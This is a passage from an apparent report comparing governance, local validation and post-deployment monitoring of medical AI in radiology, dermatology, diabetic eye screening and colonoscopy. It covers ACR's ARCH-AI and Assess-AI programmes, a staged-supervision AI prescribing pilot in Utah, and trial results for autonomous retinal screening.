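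The European survey is more useful on institutions. Only 9.4% of respondents said their department had a dedicated AI budget, and 28.7% didn't know. Half named cost as a barrier, 35.5% a lack of validation, and 27.4% a lack of vision, policy or ownership. Among those who used AI in practice, 28.8% were familiar with both the regulatory class of their tools and the rules for monitoring them after sale. This suggests that a radiology department can have approved software connected to its image archive while many of its staff don't know what the approval covers.

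Radiology respondents used LLMs much less than gastroenterologists did. About a quarter used them at all, mostly for research and writing, and 17 (3%) used them for screening or diagnosis. In the European survey of gastroenterologists, roughly a third of respondents used LLMs to support clinical decisions, but that survey took place about 18 months later, and chatbots spread quickly in between.

### Recognition and accreditation in American radiology

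In 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) began recognising departments for their oversight of AI, under a programme called ARCH-AI. ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* lists the criteria: a governance group, an inventory of the AI models in use, a security or compliance check before installation, a documented test on local data, training for users, and monitoring. A department that does all this meets most of the definition of institutional use and has validated its tools locally.

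The weakness of the ACR programme is that departments attest to their own compliance. It still goes further than anything gastroenterology has, because it at least requires departments to record which AI tools they use. The university hospital in Bern was the first participant outside the United States.

In May 2026 the ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued more detailed guidance, the *Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. Under this guidance, a department should keep a record of each model's version, installation date, intended purpose, local test results, training logs and monitoring data. It should agree on acceptable performance before testing. It may also track how often doctors override the software, which would show whether they ignore it or follow it too readily.

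The radiology guidance says that the clinician who requests a model, whom it calls the clinical champion, should not sit on the group that judges it. This addresses a conflict of interest that FAIR-AI leaves open by letting a tool's owner certify it. ARCH-AI's criteria, however, say that the governance group should include a clinical champion. ARCH-AI may mean a champion of AI in general, but a department applying for recognition can't tell from the criteria.

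The guidance states that it is educational and should not be treated as a legal standard of care. Formal accreditation would have more force, and the college expects to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation exists, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. Imaging Technology News reports that the accreditation announced in December 2026 will also cover some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. No inspections have taken place under it yet.

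### A registry for AI performance

The college's registry, Assess-AI, comes closest to a working audit system. In June 2026 it included 26 health systems with 171 facilities, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI*. That is a small number compared with the thousands of facilities that already send data to the college's other registries, but many of those not yet in Assess-AI already have the necessary connection.

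Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, who work on these programmes, explain how it operates.

1. The hospital sends the AI's result, the radiologist's report and details of the scan, after removing the patient's identity.
2. An LLM reads the report and extracts whether the radiologist described the finding in question, such as bleeding in the brain.
3. The registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and compares the hospital with others.
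4. Where they disagree, staff at the hospital can re-identify the case locally, open the images and work out who was right.

The registry also records software versions and scanner details. If agreement drops after a scanner upgrade, the hospital can connect the two and raise the problem with the supplier. An endoscopy unit would have no comparable warning if its camera supplier changed the image settings.

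Agreement between an AI tool and a radiologist is a weaker measure than accuracy, because both may miss the same tumour or the radiologist may accept a false alarm. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, acknowledges in Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, that such comparisons don't give a tool's sensitivity or specificity. She proposes that radiologists also check a sample of cases in which the two agree.

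Suppose the AI and the reports disagree on 40 of 1,000 scans, and reviewers find that the AI was wrong in 30 of them. They then check 100 of the 960 scans where the two agreed and find that both the AI and the report were wrong in two. That rate suggests about 19 errors across all 960, for a total of about 49 AI errors rather than the 30 found by reviewing only the disagreements. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two errors in the sample.

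The method becomes circular when AI drafts the report, because a radiologist who signs a draft with few changes will appear to agree with the software nearly every time. ACR says it is working on an automated way to assess report-drafting models.

When an endoscopist removes a polyp, a laboratory identifies it independently of the doctor's judgment and the software's output. Endoscopy units therefore routinely collect a better check on positive findings than most radiology departments do, but they don't link the laboratory results to a record of what the software marked. Doctors in both specialties are slow to find out about growths that they and the AI both missed.

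### Dermatology and the Utah pilot

Survey evidence on dermatologists is limited. For comparison with Spain, Crespo and colleagues cite research in which dermatologists reported low confidence in using AI and a strong demand for training. They defend their own survey's 9.9% response rate as similar to those of radiology and dermatology surveys, so the dermatology figures, like their own, probably over-represent doctors interested in AI.

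A prescribing pilot in Utah is more instructive. On 5 October 2026 an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The state approved the arrangement, and the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens in steps:

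- for the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription
- up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards
- from then on, a physician checks a weekly sample

This plan is a better design for auditable use than anything in routine gastroenterology, because the AI and a physician make separate decisions that anyone can compare. It also sets out in advance when supervision changes, which most hospital policies leave to whoever is in charge.

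The samples are small, though, so even if the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne creams, but it would be too high for drugs that can cause liver failure.

The weekly sample could also be slow to reveal a problem. If 1% of prescriptions had errors and the reviewer checked 20 a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week and wait more than five weeks on average for the first one. A sensible version of the plan would return to full approval after every significant software update, because results from the 500 earlier patients would give the state little evidence about a changed model.

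A complete audit has to follow up on the prescriptions to find out whether each patient's skin improved, whether the treatment caused a reaction and whether the patient had acne at all. Sampling the people the AI turned away would also help.

Gastroenterologists could use the staged approach to set follow-up dates after polyp removal. A hospital might let an LLM propose the interval, have a doctor approve the first few hundred proposals, and then have a doctor check only a sample, with extra checks for patients who have many polyps. The approach wouldn't work for CADe, because the endoscopist has to respond to a marker within seconds and there is no order that a second doctor could hold back.

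### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Ophthalmology went further and did so earlier. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices, so screening programmes photograph the retina and refer anyone with signs of damage. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which gives a result without a doctor reading the photographs.

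*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It produced a result for 96.1% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the independent grading makes the comparison more trustworthy. A competitor, EyeArt, later detected 95.5% and cleared 85.0% in its own trial.

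These figures aren't directly comparable to CADe's, because no specialist checks the software's result before the patient receives it. If 1,000 people took the IDx-DR test and 100 of them had the disease, the test would find about 87 of those cases and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease, nearly half of all its referrals. Patients it misses go home with a normal result, so the test's safety depends partly on regular rescreening.

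The trial was good validation before approval, and it took place in the kind of clinic that would use the product. Local conditions can still affect how well a system works. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) followed a different system, from Google, in clinics in Thailand and found that it rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses had to take the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. Rejecting bad images is a useful quality check, but patients whose images are rejected may have to travel to a specialist.

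Uptake was slow after approval. Wu and colleagues (2023) analysed American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for this kind of test up to June 2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. Use may have grown considerably since then. Crespo and colleagues report that eye doctors are broadly positive, though their views vary with the application, and that many often ask for more transparency about how the software reaches its results.

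### What accounts for the differences

The form of the images explains a good deal.

| | CADe in colonoscopy | Mammography AI | Diabetic eye screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software analyses | Live video | Stored X-ray images | Stored photographs |
| When someone acts on the result | Within seconds | After the woman has left | Often at the same visit |
| Can another reader repeat the test later? | Only if the unit kept a recording | Yes | Yes |
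| Who controls what the software sees | The endoscopist, throughout | The radiographer who positions the breast | The person who takes the photograph |

Radiology departments already keep their images and reports in a central archive. Before using a new version of AI software on patients, a department can run it on last year's mammograms and compare the results with known cancers. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends this kind of validation on representative local data. Hospitals could then adjust the threshold at which the software flags a finding, where the product and the law allow it. An endoscopy unit can rerun software on recorded colonoscopies, but the recordings show only what the doctor pointed the camera at.

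That dependence on the operator is the hardest difference to remove. When two radiologists read the same mammogram, a trial can attribute different results to the reading, but two endoscopists examining the same patient would produce different videos. One may expose the bowel behind every fold while the other shows the software much less of it. CADe's effect therefore varies between doctors and hospitals. For the same reason, doctors' unaided skill matters more in endoscopy than in eye screening, where clinic staff can learn to take the photographs without being able to diagnose the disease.

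Payment affects both uptake and record-keeping. Mammography AI can save enough of radiologists' time to offset its price, though half of the European radiologists still named cost as a barrier. CADe has no such offset because it doesn't save endoscopists time. American clinics have been able to bill for autonomous eye screening under its own code since 2021. Each bill records that the test took place, so researchers could count its use from insurance claims. When a hospital buys a CADe unit outright, there is no such billing record of the examinations it assists.
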